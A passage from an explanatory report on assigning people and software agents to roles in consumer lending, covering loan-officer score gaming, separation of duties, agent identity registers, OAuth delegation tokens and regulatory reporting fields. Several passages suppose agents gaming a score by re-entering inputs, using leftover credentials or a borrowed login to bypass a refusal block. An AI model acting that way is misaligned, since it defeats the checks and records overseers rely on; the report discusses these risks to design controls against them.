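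The gap was wider where underwriters had a motive to stretch the rules. The lender competed for loans in auctions. It required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. To win an auction, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower attractive terms on a loan just below that limit. Among loans just below the limit, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for those the machine underwrote than for those people underwrote.

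Jansen and colleagues report, in the version published in 2025, that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, and that people fell behind on riskier and more complex ones. This counts against the usual advice to automate the easy cases and give people the hard ones, which is how the invented lender works. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, though. It measured profit and default only on loans that the lender made, so it can't show how many refused applicants would have repaid. Some of the extra profit also probably came from the higher interest rates that borrowers paid.

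In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied what people add to a model's advice at 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The firms use a neural network's monthly scores and recommended credit limits. From the end of November 2018, a random half of them could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. These firms' deviations from the model's recommendations grew 18% more than those of the other firms. Their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores also improved more in the period up to February 2019.

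That improvement came only from customers the model had little information about, namely private firms with neither public accounts nor social media accounts. Discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media. When sellers were competing hard for a customer, discretion led to worse credit risk but more orders, so some sellers may have accepted the risk deliberately. The experiment was short, and people who sell to the same customers month after month learn things that a consumer lender's underwriter won't.

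Still, the invented lender can use this result to check whether its underwriters add new information, since they read the same documents as the drafting agent. They do if they also phone an employer or ask the applicant about an odd payment. But if they only reread the file, the experiment gives little reason to expect better predictions from them, though their involvement may still be useful under data protection law.

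Evidence about language-model agents is much more limited. In Tiwari's prototype, agents fetch lending policy and portfolio data and place them alongside the model's prediction, and a human reviewer makes the final decision. The system sent 43 of 45 test requests to the right component. But Tiwari tried the complete workflow on only one applicant, to check that all the parts were present and valid, and did not measure whether it improved reviewers' decisions.

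The lender could find out by adapting the car lender's method. It could give underwriters the agent's draft in only a random half of the referred cases, then compare the decisions, the time taken and the later defaults between the two halves. Khoei observes that lenders vary considerably in how far they automate underwriting, despite the reported advantages. One sensible reason for caution is that a model learns from past conditions, while an underwriter may hear of a large local employer's closure before any of its workers miss a payment.

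### Data entry as a decision role

Typing in the applicant's income belongs on the list of steps, though it is easy to omit because it looks like clerical work. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes a large European bank that automatically rejected any consumer loan application with a rating below a cut-off. Loan officers could not override the result, but they could change the inputs and request a new rating.

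Loan officers often scored the same application more than once. Between May 2008 and June 2010, 5,634 officers ran 442,255 scorings on 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 per application. Their bonus, up to a quarter of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether borrowers repaid.

In one case from May 2009, an officer entered a request for a €4,000 loan from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The application failed because its rating was 12 and the bank required 11 or lower. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

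Some repeated entries must have been honest corrections, but the overall pattern is hard to explain that way. The number of scorings jumped for applications that had just missed the cut-off, and when the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, the jump moved to the new line. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of scorings was also associated with a 10–15% higher default rate, after allowing for differences between loans, customers and officers. Re-entries made within minutes were a worse sign than those made after days. The later published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), puts the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity.

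The bank's official systems kept only the final scoring. The researchers could see the earlier attempts because a seldom-used risk management system had archived them all. Anyone relying on the official file would have concluded that a rule approved the loan, although an officer had chosen the numbers that led to the approval.

The invented lender's intake agent has the same power over the 6,500 automatic approvals. It earns no bonus, but a developer might reward it for the share of files it completes, or instruct it to "resolve" applications that fail. It could then try different readings of a blurred payslip until the score passed. The lender should treat intake as a decision role, keep a record of every scoring, and require a different person or agent to authorise a second attempt.

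### Separating the proposer from the approver

*Separation of duties* means dividing a transaction so that no single actor can complete it alone. An actor who proposes a loan should not also approve it, because whatever led to a bad proposal, such as a bonus, a bribe or a misread document, is likely to lead to a bad approval too. *Credit Risk Management*, from the online reference work Open Risk Manual, lists segregation and independence of functions among the principles that European guidelines expect lenders to follow when managing credit risk.

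Berg (2014), whose research with Puri and Rocholl had shown loan officers gaming a score, measured what such a division can achieve. *Playing the devil's advocate* covers 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank's systems sorted applications into green, yellow and red by credit rating and by the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Loan officers could grant green applications themselves. Yellow ones, about 11% of the total, needed a risk manager's approval, and the bank rejected red ones outright.

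Loan officers earned more by lending more. Risk managers received a fixed salary, never spoke to the borrowers, and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. Until May 2009, only loans above 100% of the property's value needed their approval. Among borrowers with fairly good ratings, loans above that line defaulted less often than those below it (1.77% against 5.26%), although they would be expected to default more often. When the bank extended the requirement to more loans, defaults fell only in the newly covered groups. Berg estimates that the risk managers' involvement cut default rates by more than half.

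These results seem to conflict with the car-loan experiment, in which people did worse than a machine. The difference may be that the car underwriters had reasons to win business, while the risk managers had reasons to look for problems. The risk managers also turned down about a fifth of the applications that reached them, and some of those applicants might have repaid. The invented lender's approver therefore needs a different goal from the proposer, as well as a different name.

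Software can enforce part of the separation. In role-based access control, a system attaches permissions to roles and assigns the roles to user accounts. *Static separation* prevents any account from holding two conflicting roles, such as proposer and approver. *Dynamic separation* lets an account hold both but not use them together, typically within one login session. This makes it easier for underwriters to cover for absent colleagues. But a session-based rule doesn't stop an underwriter from proposing a loan on Monday and approving it on Tuesday, so the lender also needs a rule that whoever proposed a particular loan cannot approve it.

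None of these rules detects that two accounts run on the same language model. Suppose the intake agent misreads 5% of the 10,000 files, and a second agent that checks them would also misread 5%. An error gets through when both misread the same file, which happens with probability *p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each agent's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), 25 misread files get through each month. With *r* = 0.5, about 260 get through. If both agents always misread the same files (*r* = 1), all 500 get through because the second agent catches none of the errors.

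Two copies of one model have the same training, so their errors are likely to overlap. Telling the second copy to act as a sceptical reviewer may well help, but it remains the same model. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's role as part of its prompt, the text that guides the model without altering its parameters. Agreement between agents does not prove that they are right. Tiwari cites an earlier study of language models as evaluators, which found that consistent automated judgements did not necessarily match human ratings.

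The lender should count two agents on the same model as one actor for catching mistakes, unless its own tests show otherwise. It can test them by planting known errors in a sample of files and counting how many both agents miss. It should run the same test when the second agent uses another supplier's model, because the two models' training data may overlap. The agents should still have separate accounts, so that a thief who takes over the proposing agent's account cannot use it to approve a loan.

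### How much each actor may approve

A lender also has to decide how large a risk each person or program may accept. The EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* require European banks to define each decision-maker's powers, and this requirement also covers automated models, according to Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making*. A bank should assign decision-makers by objective criteria, including indicators of risk, and base the limits at each level on its overall appetite for risk.

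The guidelines allow programs to make some decisions. In its reply to comments on the draft, the EBA (2020) clarified that banks can use automatic models, such as scorecards, for small loans if the models meet certain governance requirements. According to Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, banks must also document how they use a model's output in decisions and monitor how automated decisions affect the quality of the loan portfolio.

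The 2019 draft also proposed limiting how many approvals a person could give under delegated authority. One *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* objected that the number of approvals depends on the volume of business and doesn't measure the quality of the staff. A second response argued that more delegated decisions do not mean more risk. This is a fair point about people, because an underwriter can read only a limited number of files in a day, and two underwriters' mistakes will often differ.

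A cap on total approvals makes more sense for programs. Suppose the approval rules may grant loans of up to €10,000. In a month, 6,500 such loans could add up to €65 million, and a faulty score would affect them all in the same way. The lender should limit both the size of each loan and the total the rules may approve in a day. Once the rules reach the daily limit, further cases should wait until the operator has checked the system. The drafting agent may not approve any loans. An underwriter's limit can rise with experience, and loans above it should go to somebody more senior.

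### Review time, referral and fallback

These choices depend on how much time the seven underwriters have. Together they have 50,400 minutes a month for 3,500 cases, or 14.4 minutes per case. If the lender became nervous about its rules and raised the threshold, sending them 1,500 more cases, that would fall to about 10.1 minutes. The underwriters would have 30% less time for each case, including the proposed refusals, where the lender most needs to show that somebody considered the file.

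The lender could keep the 1,500 proposed refusals at 14.4 minutes each, which would leave about 8.2 minutes for each of the other 3,500 cases. To keep 14.4 minutes for every case, it would need ten underwriters instead of seven.

Whether the extra referrals are worthwhile depends on what the underwriters would do with them. Berg's mortgage study supports referring cases near a threshold, but the bank referred only about one in nine, and it sent them to people whose job was to find problems. The slider experiment suggests that underwriters will add little if they have no new information, and the car-loan experiment suggests that they may do worse than the model on the riskier cases. The invented lender would probably gain more by referring a few hundred cases with a specific problem, such as an income that doesn't match the bank statements, and giving the underwriters time to make a phone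 call.

The referral rule should run outside the agent whose work it controls. An agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, a problem Feng and colleagues list as open. Zhao and colleagues treat mandatory approval as a constraint on execution that the agent cannot bypass. At the lender, the database should reject any refusal that lacks an underwriter's decision, whatever the drafting agent concludes. The rule also needs inputs that the referring actor can't quietly alter, or re-entering debts and incomes will again be a way to avoid review.

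The same arithmetic applies to the fallback. If the drafting agent fails, underwriters can work from the file and the score, though more slowly, and the lender can let the queue grow for a few days. If the approval rules fail, sending every application to a person would give seven underwriters 10,000 cases, with about five minutes per case. It would be better to hold the affected applications, tell the applicants about the delay, and let the underwriters take the most urgent ones first.

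## Appointing people and software agents to roles

The invented lender has to appoint a particular person or software agent to each role. A plan that gives the 1,500 proposed refusals to "an underwriter" doesn't authorise anyone in particular. An assignment is valid when somebody with enough authority makes it and enters it in the assignment register before the work starts.

Nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. If the head of underwriting may approve loans up to €50,000, they can't give a colleague a limit of €80,000. An inspector should be able to trace each limit in the register back to the lender's board.

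### Appointing a person

Suppose the lender appoints H. Lindqvist as one of its seven underwriters. The register must include her name, because "underwriting team" doesn't identify anyone who can explain what they read. It should also point to dated evidence of her lending experience and of her training on the score and the drafting agent. The lender would need the same evidence to show that it met the AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers.

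Lindqvist's authority covers referred loans up to €25,000, and larger ones go to a senior underwriter. The appointment must also allow time for the work, which is 120 hours a month for 500 cases.

A deputy also needs time for the extra cases. If one underwriter is away for a month and the other six share the work, each has about 583 cases and 12.3 minutes per case instead of 14.4. The deputy should have a separate entry in the register, with their own limit and dates. If a colleague covers for Lindqvist under her login, the record names the wrong person from the first case.

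The appointment also needs start and end dates, so that somebody has to decide whether to renew it. Lindqvist should accept it in writing. Otherwise she may not learn what she is accountable for until a refused applicant complains.

### Appointing a software agent

In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, Fisher and Galluzzo warn against letting an agent use an employee's login, even though this is often the quickest way to get the agent working. They argue that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Otherwise nobody can later prove whether the employee or the agent acted.

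A borrowed login would also bypass the database's block on refusals that lack an underwriter's decision. If the drafting agent is logged in as Lindqvist, it can write "declined" and the database will accept the entry as hers.

The agent's identifier can stay the same for years while almost everything that determines its behaviour changes. The register therefore also needs the versions of three things:

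- the language model, by its exact release and not only its product name;
- the instructions the lender gives it;
- the tools it can use, such as a payslip reader or a connection to the document store.

The lender can store the full text of the instructions with a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) similarly propose recording an agent's objectives, constraints, permissions, configuration and policies when it starts. They have not tested the framework in practice. Their sample activity log for an email agent shows why the starting record matters, because the printed lines identify the language model that wrote the email but don't include the instructions it followed.

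For a software agent, test results take the place of training records. An agent's past performance is a much less reliable guide than a person's experience, so the tests should cover the version the lender is appointing. An agent that read payslips well last month may read them worse after a model update.

The technical permissions of the agent's account should match the actions the agent is permitted to take. An instruction not to refuse applicants is a weak control if the account can write refusals. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents may try several routes to a goal, including using credentials that a former user left behind. The drafting agent's account should therefore be able to write only recommendations in the decision field.

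An agent's appointment and its credentials both need expiry dates. The appointment might last three or six months, after which the accountable person must renew it. The credentials should last minutes or hours. Many agents instead use a long-lived *API key*, a fixed code that gives anyone who has it access to a service. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it.

The accountable person has to be a named employee with the power to withdraw the agent. A supplier may owe the lender compensation under a contract, but the supplier can't explain why the lender gave the agent a role in refusing loans.

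### When one agent calls another

When one agent asks another for help, the record has to show both. Suppose Lindqvist asks the drafting agent for a recommendation, but a bank statement is missing. The drafting agent then asks the intake agent to fetch it from the document store.

The usual way to control such requests is an *access token*, a digital pass that a program presents to another system. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program obtain one without receiving anyone's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next system in the chain.

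Their specification separates two arrangements. Under *impersonation*, a program receives a token that identifies only the person it acts for, so the receiving system can't tell the two apart. Under *delegation*, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the party acted for and the party acting. At the lender, delegation would work like this:

1. Lindqvist logs in and receives a token with her identifier in the subject field, `sub`.
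2. The drafting agent sends the lender's authorisation server two tokens, Lindqvist's and its own. The server checks that this agent may act for her. It can use an optional field, `may_act`, which lists who is eligible.
3. The server issues a new token. Lindqvist is still the subject, and an actor field, `act`, identifies the drafting agent. The token allows the agent to read this file and write a recommendation.
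4. The drafting agent calls the intake agent and presents this token. The intake agent exchanges it, together with its own, for a token that only allows it to read documents in the case.
5. The document store checks the last token, releases the bank statement and logs the request.

The main fields of the last token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "lindqvist",
  "scope": "case-documents.read",
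  "act": {
    "sub": "intake-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "drafting-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the intake agent, which is the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the drafting agent, which acted earlier. An investigator who reads the fields from the inside out can see that the request went from Lindqvist to the drafting agent and then to the intake agent.

If the intake agent reused the drafting agent's token, the document store would log the drafting agent as the actor. Someone investigating a misread bank statement would then test the wrong program. The intake agent would also gain permission to write recommendations, which would undo the separation between the two roles. The lender couldn't block one agent without blocking the other.

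Omitting the actor's own token has a similar effect. Jones and colleagues note that when a program sends only the subject's token, delegation is impossible and the exchange results in impersonation. So a lender could adopt the standard and still record only Lindqvist's name in its logs.

Delegation tokens also have limits. Under the specification, a receiving system may base access decisions on the current actor but not on earlier actors, whose names are included only for information. To stop the drafting agent from getting a rejected application scored again through the intake agent, the lender has to apply this restriction at the authorisation server, before the token exchange.

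Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but also lacks common rules for preserving and checking a delegation path across several exchanges. Their draft proposes six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain each recipient can see. Until suppliers agree on one, the lender should test whether its own systems keep every actor in the chain.

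Two agents on the same platform may also share one registration with the authorisation server. If the lender relied on the registered client's identifier, its intake and drafting agents could appear as one agent. The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) therefore separates the registered client, the party that authorised the action and the actor that carried it out.

An agent can act for several people within one task, according to Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*. If the drafting agent prepares a batch for three underwriters, it needs a separate token for each underwriter's cases, because a single token would attribute two underwriters' requests to the third.

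The lender should settle routine permissions when it appoints the agents and ask Lindqvist only about unusual ones. If she had to approve every request between agents, and each case brought five requests that took her 20 seconds each, they would use up 100 seconds, or about 12% of her 14.4 minutes. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that people who face too many such requests start to click "allow" without thinking.

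### Matching the lender's roles to technical standards

Lawyers, credit managers and software engineers use different words for the participants in a chain. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, offer a partial translation. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. This version was valid until 19 November 2026 and is not a standard. It matches three roles to the terms in OAuth and in WIMSE, a set of draft standards for identifying running programs, or *workloads*:

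| Role in the draft | OAuth term | WIMSE term | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Resource owner | Principal of a run, or a workload if only machines take part | Lindqvist, when she asks for a recommendation |
| AI agent | Client | Workload with its own credential, marked as an AI agent | The drafting agent, and the intake agent it calls |
| External service or tool | Resource server | Workload on the service side, or an endpoint in another organisation | The document store |

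The term "resource owner" fits a customer who lets an app read their own calendar, but not Lindqvist, who doesn't own the applicant's bank statements and can only pass on access that the lender gave her. A token with her name in the subject field shows whom the agent was acting for, but it doesn't make her the accountable person for the agent. That person may be a manager she has never met, so the register has to record their name.

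No employee requests the approval rules' decision on any of the 6,500 loans, so the lender shouldn't put a manager's name in the subject field just to fill it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz allow the user to be an organisation, which is more accurate here.

They also treat a *sub-agent* as a position in the chain, not a type of program. The intake agent is a sub-agent when the drafting agent calls it, but not when it gathers documents for a new application. The register should therefore list the intake agent's usual work separately from the tasks it may accept from other agents.

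The draft also shows how unsettled these conventions are. According to its text, a human user is the subject of every token in a run, but its example token has the agent in the subject field and the user in a separate list. The field names are only placeholders. Still, a lender that buys software from two suppliers should check where each one records the person and the agent before combining their logs.

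NIST is working on the same questions. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked which details an agent's identity must include, and whether these should be fixed or change with the task. The lender's register does both, with a fixed identifier and dated versions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in September and continued its series on agents in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

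### Senior managers and regulators

A token can identify the actors, but a regulator also wants to know which executive is responsible for them. The UK's Senior Managers Regime requires people to get regulatory approval before they take up certain senior functions at a financial firm. Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities* describing the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against a senior manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

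If the invented lender were British, one senior manager's statement might cover consumer lending. That would identify who is responsible for the area but not who approved the drafting agent's latest instructions. The register should name someone who works closely enough with the agent to explain it, and link that person to the senior manager. Naming the senior manager in every row would be simpler, but that person probably couldn't explain why a particular instruction changed.

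The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British lenders' conduct, is applying this existing regime to agents. In November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that it also wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

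It is less clear what a senior manager has to do in practice. In October the regulator published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes them as help in applying the existing rules. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). Both descriptions can be right, because the existing rules require a senior manager to take reasonable steps, but "reasonable" is hard to judge for an agent that drafts 3,500 recommendations a month. A dated register would help a senior manager show what they did. It would also show if they left an agent running after its appointment had expired.

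FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, listed risks from software agents in its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025. These include agents acting without human approval, exceeding their intended authority, or taking a series of steps that is hard to trace. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, track their actions and restrict what they can do. Its Rule 3110 already requires brokerage firms to record the names of their supervisors and the dates of their appointments, and a register of agents extends this practice to software.

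Singapore has taken a similar approach. In November 2025 its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines that would have financial firms keep an inventory of their AI, including agents. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees the technology sector, published a voluntary framework for agents. The framework recommends limiting risks in advance, for example by restricting an agent's access to tools, and keeping people meaningfully accountable.

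### An assignment register for the invented lender

The register below has one row per role. The names, versions and limits are invented, and all dates are in 2026.

| Role | Holder and version | Permitted actions and limits | Accountable person | Deputy or fallback | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | `intake-agent`; model release 3.1, instructions 7, tool set 4 | Gather documents; request one score per application | L. Brandt, head of operations | Staff handle urgent files | 2 Mar – 31 May |
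| Scoring | `risk-model`, version 4.2 | Score applications; no decisions | J. Pereira, head of credit risk | Hold applications | 2 Mar – 31 Aug |
| Automatic approval | `approval-rules`, version 9 | Approve loans up to €10,000 each and €3 million a day; no refusals | J. Pereira | Hold applications; underwriters take urgent ones | 2 Mar – 31 Aug |
| Drafting | `drafting-agent`; model release 5.0, instructions 12, tool set 2 | Recommend decisions; ask the intake agent for documents | R. Adeyemi, head of underwriting | Underwriters work from the file and score | 2 Mar – 31 May |
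| Underwriter | H. Lindqvist | Approve or refuse referred loans up to €25,000; 500 cases in 120 hours a month | H. Lindqvist for each decision; R. Adeyemi for the caseload | S. Marin | 2 Mar – 31 Aug |
| Reviewer | T. Moreau | Examine a sample after decisions take effect; reopen cases | T. Moreau | K. Osei | 2 Mar – 31 Aug |
| Operator | D. Hall | Stop any program; no decisions on individual cases | D. Hall for each intervention; L. Brandt for staffing | P. Varga | 2 Mar – 31 Aug |

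The other six underwriters and all the deputies have their own rows. Each full entry also identifies who made the appointment, the responsible senior manager, and the evidence of training or testing. The drafting agent's full entry includes the hash of instructions 12.

The underwriter's row splits accountability between Lindqvist and Adeyemi because Lindqvist makes the decisions but Adeyemi sets her caseload. The reviewer doesn't report to Adeyemi because Adeyemi might prefer not to hear about mistakes.

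### Changes that need a new row

The lender should start a new row whenever the old one would mislead someone investigating a decision. It should close the old row with an end time and keep it, because earlier decisions still depend on it.

A model update needs a new row even if the supplier keeps the product's name, and so does any change to an agent's instructions, however small. The drafting agent handles about 167 cases on an average working day. If the lender replaces instructions 12 with instructions 13 at 11:00 on 14 April and the register gives only the date, nobody can tell from the register which instructions applied to each of that day's cases.

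Giving the agent a new tool or a higher limit requires a row, because either changes what the agent can do. Moving the agent to another server or issuing a new token does not require one if the version and permissions stay the same.

When Lindqvist leaves, the lender must end her row, close her login and reassign her open cases. A token that the drafting agent obtained on her behalf could keep working after her login is closed, until the token expires. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another doesn't tightly link the two, so cancelling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second. Short expiry times limit this problem, and the lender can also build its systems to pass cancellations along the chain of tokens.

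If Adeyemi leaves, the drafting agent needs a new row even though the software hasn't changed. The lender should appoint a successor before Adeyemi's last day or suspend the agent. The successor will have to explain the agent's work after taking over, so they should review its tests and permissions first.

### Signs of a poor register

Shared accounts are the easiest failure to spot. A login that is active on two machines at once, or that is used to draft recommendations at three in the morning and refuse loans at ten, probably belongs to more than one actor. The register may list Lindqvist and the drafting agent correctly, but an investigator can't use it to tell which of them acted if both appear in the logs as `lindqvist`.

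Agents often still list an owner who has left, because nobody checks which agents staff are accountable for when they leave. The lender can compare the accountable persons in its register with the payroll every month. It should also look for owners who have moved to another department, and for rows that name a committee or a shared mailbox.

Agents that no one owns may not appear in the register. For example, an underwriter might install an assistant on a work laptop to summarise bank statements. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that such agents can impersonate their users and gain broad access, and are hard for the firm to track in a central list. To find them, the lender has to compare the register with its active accounts, software inventory and bills from model suppliers. It should suspend any agent missing from the register until someone with the authority to appoint it does so.

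## How existing regulatory records name people and programs

The invented lender's assignment register shows who held each role, but the lender must still choose what to write beside each decision. Regulators in other fields have dealt with this for years. Securities firms in Britain and the EU report whether a person or a program chose each investment. American lenders enter a special code on some mortgages when a scorecard replaces the underwriter. Each regulator designed its format for its own purposes, so the lender can borrow parts of these formats but can't copy any of them whole.

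### Two decisions in every trade report

When an investment firm buys or sells a share, it usually has to send its regulator a transaction report by the end of the next working day. Regulators search these reports for market abuse, such as insider dealing. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) explains that people or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse", and that reports should therefore identify them. "Responsible" here means having made the decision, so a supervisor who finds the code identifying an algorithm in a report still has to ask the firm who is accountable for it.

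The report divides a trade into two decisions. The *investment decision* is the choice to buy or sell a particular share or other instrument. The *execution decision* is how to carry that out: which trading venue to use, which other firm to pass the order to, or what conditions to attach to the order. Each decision has its own field, so a report can show that a person made one and a program made the other.

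Britain inherited these rules from the EU and is now replacing them. The FCA made the new version, *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), on 30 July and published it in August. It will apply from 3 April 2028. The accompanying policy statement PS26/15, *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), cuts the report from 65 fields to 52. The investment decision moves from field 57 to field 51, and the execution decision from field 59 to field 52.

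A firm fills in the investment field only if it decided on its own behalf or for a client who had given it discretion to choose. If the client chose the share, the firm leaves the field blank.

The new table of fields appears to contain a numbering mistake. A note says that fields 41 to 52 do not apply to instruments on the FCA's reference list, which would remove the need to fill in both decision fields for most listed shares. But the note concerns details of the instrument, which end at field 50, and a separate rule requires firms to identify the decision-makers. A firm that relied on the note to omit them would take a considerable risk.

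### One trade, field by field

Suppose an investment firm in London manages a pension fund's portfolio and has discretion over it. Aoife Ryan, an Irish portfolio manager born on 4 May 1988, decides to buy 20,000 shares in a listed company. The firm's routing algorithm then chooses the trading venue.

Field 51 has to identify Ryan by a code that begins with the two letters for her nationality. For some nationalities, the rest is a national number. For Irish citizens, it is the date of birth followed by the first five letters of the first name and the first five of the surname, with a "#" for each missing letter if a name is shorter. Ryan's code is therefore `IE19880504AOIFERYAN#`.

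Field 52 contains the routing algorithm's code, say `ROUTE07`, which the firm chooses itself. The code must meet three conditions:

- it is unique to the set of code or the trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, whatever markets the algorithm trades in;
- the firm uses it consistently for that algorithm or version;
- it is unique over time, so the firm can never give it to another algorithm.

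The third condition matters most to an investigator. If the firm retires `ROUTE07` in 2029, a report from 2028 must still lead to the same algorithm. The first condition is less clear, because it doesn't say how much an algorithm must change before it needs a new identifier. "Set of code" suggests that any rewrite needs one, while "trading strategy" suggests that the firm can fix a bug and keep the old identifier. Neither phrase clearly covers a change to a software agent's written instructions, so the firm also needs something like the lender's assignment register to work out which version `ROUTE07` referred to on a given day.

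For the execution field, the FCA defines an algorithm as any system that executes transactions automatically without human intervention. A software agent that places orders by itself fits this definition, whether or not it runs on a language model.

Small changes to the story produce different entries under the 2028 rules:

| What happened | Investment decision | Execution decision |
|---|---|---|
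| Ryan picks the share; the algorithm picks the venue | Ryan's code | `ROUTE07` |
| Ryan picks the share from a model's shortlist of five; the algorithm picks the venue | Ryan's code | `ROUTE07` |
| The pension fund picks the share; the algorithm picks the venue | Blank | `ROUTE07` |
| The pension fund picks both the share and the venue | Blank | NORE |
| The pension fund sends the order itself, through electronic access that the firm provides | Blank | DEAU |
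| An employee of a New York firm picks the share; that firm's algorithm handles the order; the London venue reports the trade | NPEX | The New York firm's algorithm code |

The first two rows have identical entries. The model that narrowed thousands of shares down to five doesn't appear in the report, because the format has no field for advice.

A wrong name counts as an error, so if the firm later finds that Ryan was on leave and a deputy chose the share, it has to cancel the report and send a new one with the original reference number and trade time. The FCA will normally expect corrections going back three years instead of five, though it can ask for five in serious cases. It decided against a shorter period partly because the cost of fixing old reports gives firms a reason to get new ones right.

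### Choosing who had primary responsibility

Each decision field has space for one actor, but several people and programs may have contributed. The firm therefore has to decide which of them had *primary responsibility*, using criteria it sets itself.

The FCA says in its guidance that the named person should have "a level of practical involvement in the decisions", and that a member of senior management who has little to do with individual transactions may be the wrong choice. Ryan's head of investments might therefore be the wrong name for field 51, even if they are the right person to answer for the firm's trading under the Senior Managers Regime. At the invented lender, the equivalent entry for a refused loan would be Lindqvist, who decided the case, rather than the head of underwriting.

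The current rule, reproduced in the FCA handbook under *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires "pre-determined criteria". The new rule requires the firm only to establish criteria. A careful firm will still write and date them before it trades, so that it cannot choose the most convenient name after the regulator asks about a suspicious purchase.

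The new wording is also somewhat unclear about decisions that a person and a program share. For investment decisions, it covers cases where more than one "person or algorithm" decides, but requires the firm to determine "the person" with primary responsibility. Read literally, this would put Ryan in field 51 whenever she and an algorithm chose a share together. For execution decisions, the rule allows the criteria to identify either a person or an algorithm. The European Commission likewise expected firms to choose between the two when both took part in execution. The FCA planned to publish draft guidelines in October 2026, and it would be useful for them to settle this point.

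Suppose Ryan's firm decides that a portfolio manager has primary responsibility whenever they can change an order before it goes out. If a model proposes 300 orders in an hour and Ryan confirms them all, she has an average of 12 seconds for each. Every report would carry her code, although she could hardly have considered any of the shares. The regulator could use the guidance on practical involvement to argue against the firm's rule, but the reports would look the same as one for a share that Ryan had studied for a week.

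### When no person in the firm decided, or nobody has to name them

The execution field always needs an entry. According to Better Regulation, a legal information service that reproduces the EU guidelines on the current field 59, a firm enters NORE when someone outside the firm made the execution decision. That person could be a client who specified the venue or an employee of another company in the same group. The FCA's table defines NORE as "No one responsible within the firm".

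NORE is more informative than the blank that firms leave in the investment field. A blank can mean that the client chose the share or that somebody forgot to fill in the field, and a supervisor has to check other fields to tell which. NORE shows that the firm considered the question and had nobody to name. A person may still have made the decision, since the client may have chosen the venue carefully.

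From 2028, a new code, DEAU, will replace NORE for some trades. It applies when nobody in the firm made the execution decision and the firm had given a client *direct electronic access*, which lets the client send orders to a venue using the firm's trading code. The regulator will then be able to tell clients who send their own orders from those who give the firm detailed instructions.

NPEX is for transaction reports that British trading venues send to the FCA for firms that don't have to report their own trades, including many foreign firms. At present the venue must collect personal details about whoever at the firm made each decision. The FCA concluded that this may discourage foreign firms from trading in Britain, and that the details often contain errors because venues don't supervise those people. Under the new rules, the venue enters NPEX instead of the personal details if a person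 made the decision. If an algorithm made it, the venue must still give the algorithm's code.

As a result, the report can identify the program but not the person. This difference makes some sense because the New York firm can supply a code for its algorithm without disclosing anyone's birth date or national identity number. The FCA can ask the firm for the person's name if it needs one, or go through another public authority if the firm is abroad. But this takes longer, and the regulator can no longer search its own data for every trade by one employee of a foreign firm. If somebody there trades suspiciously in five companies' shares, the five reports will show the same firm and the same NPEX, but not that the same person was responsible.

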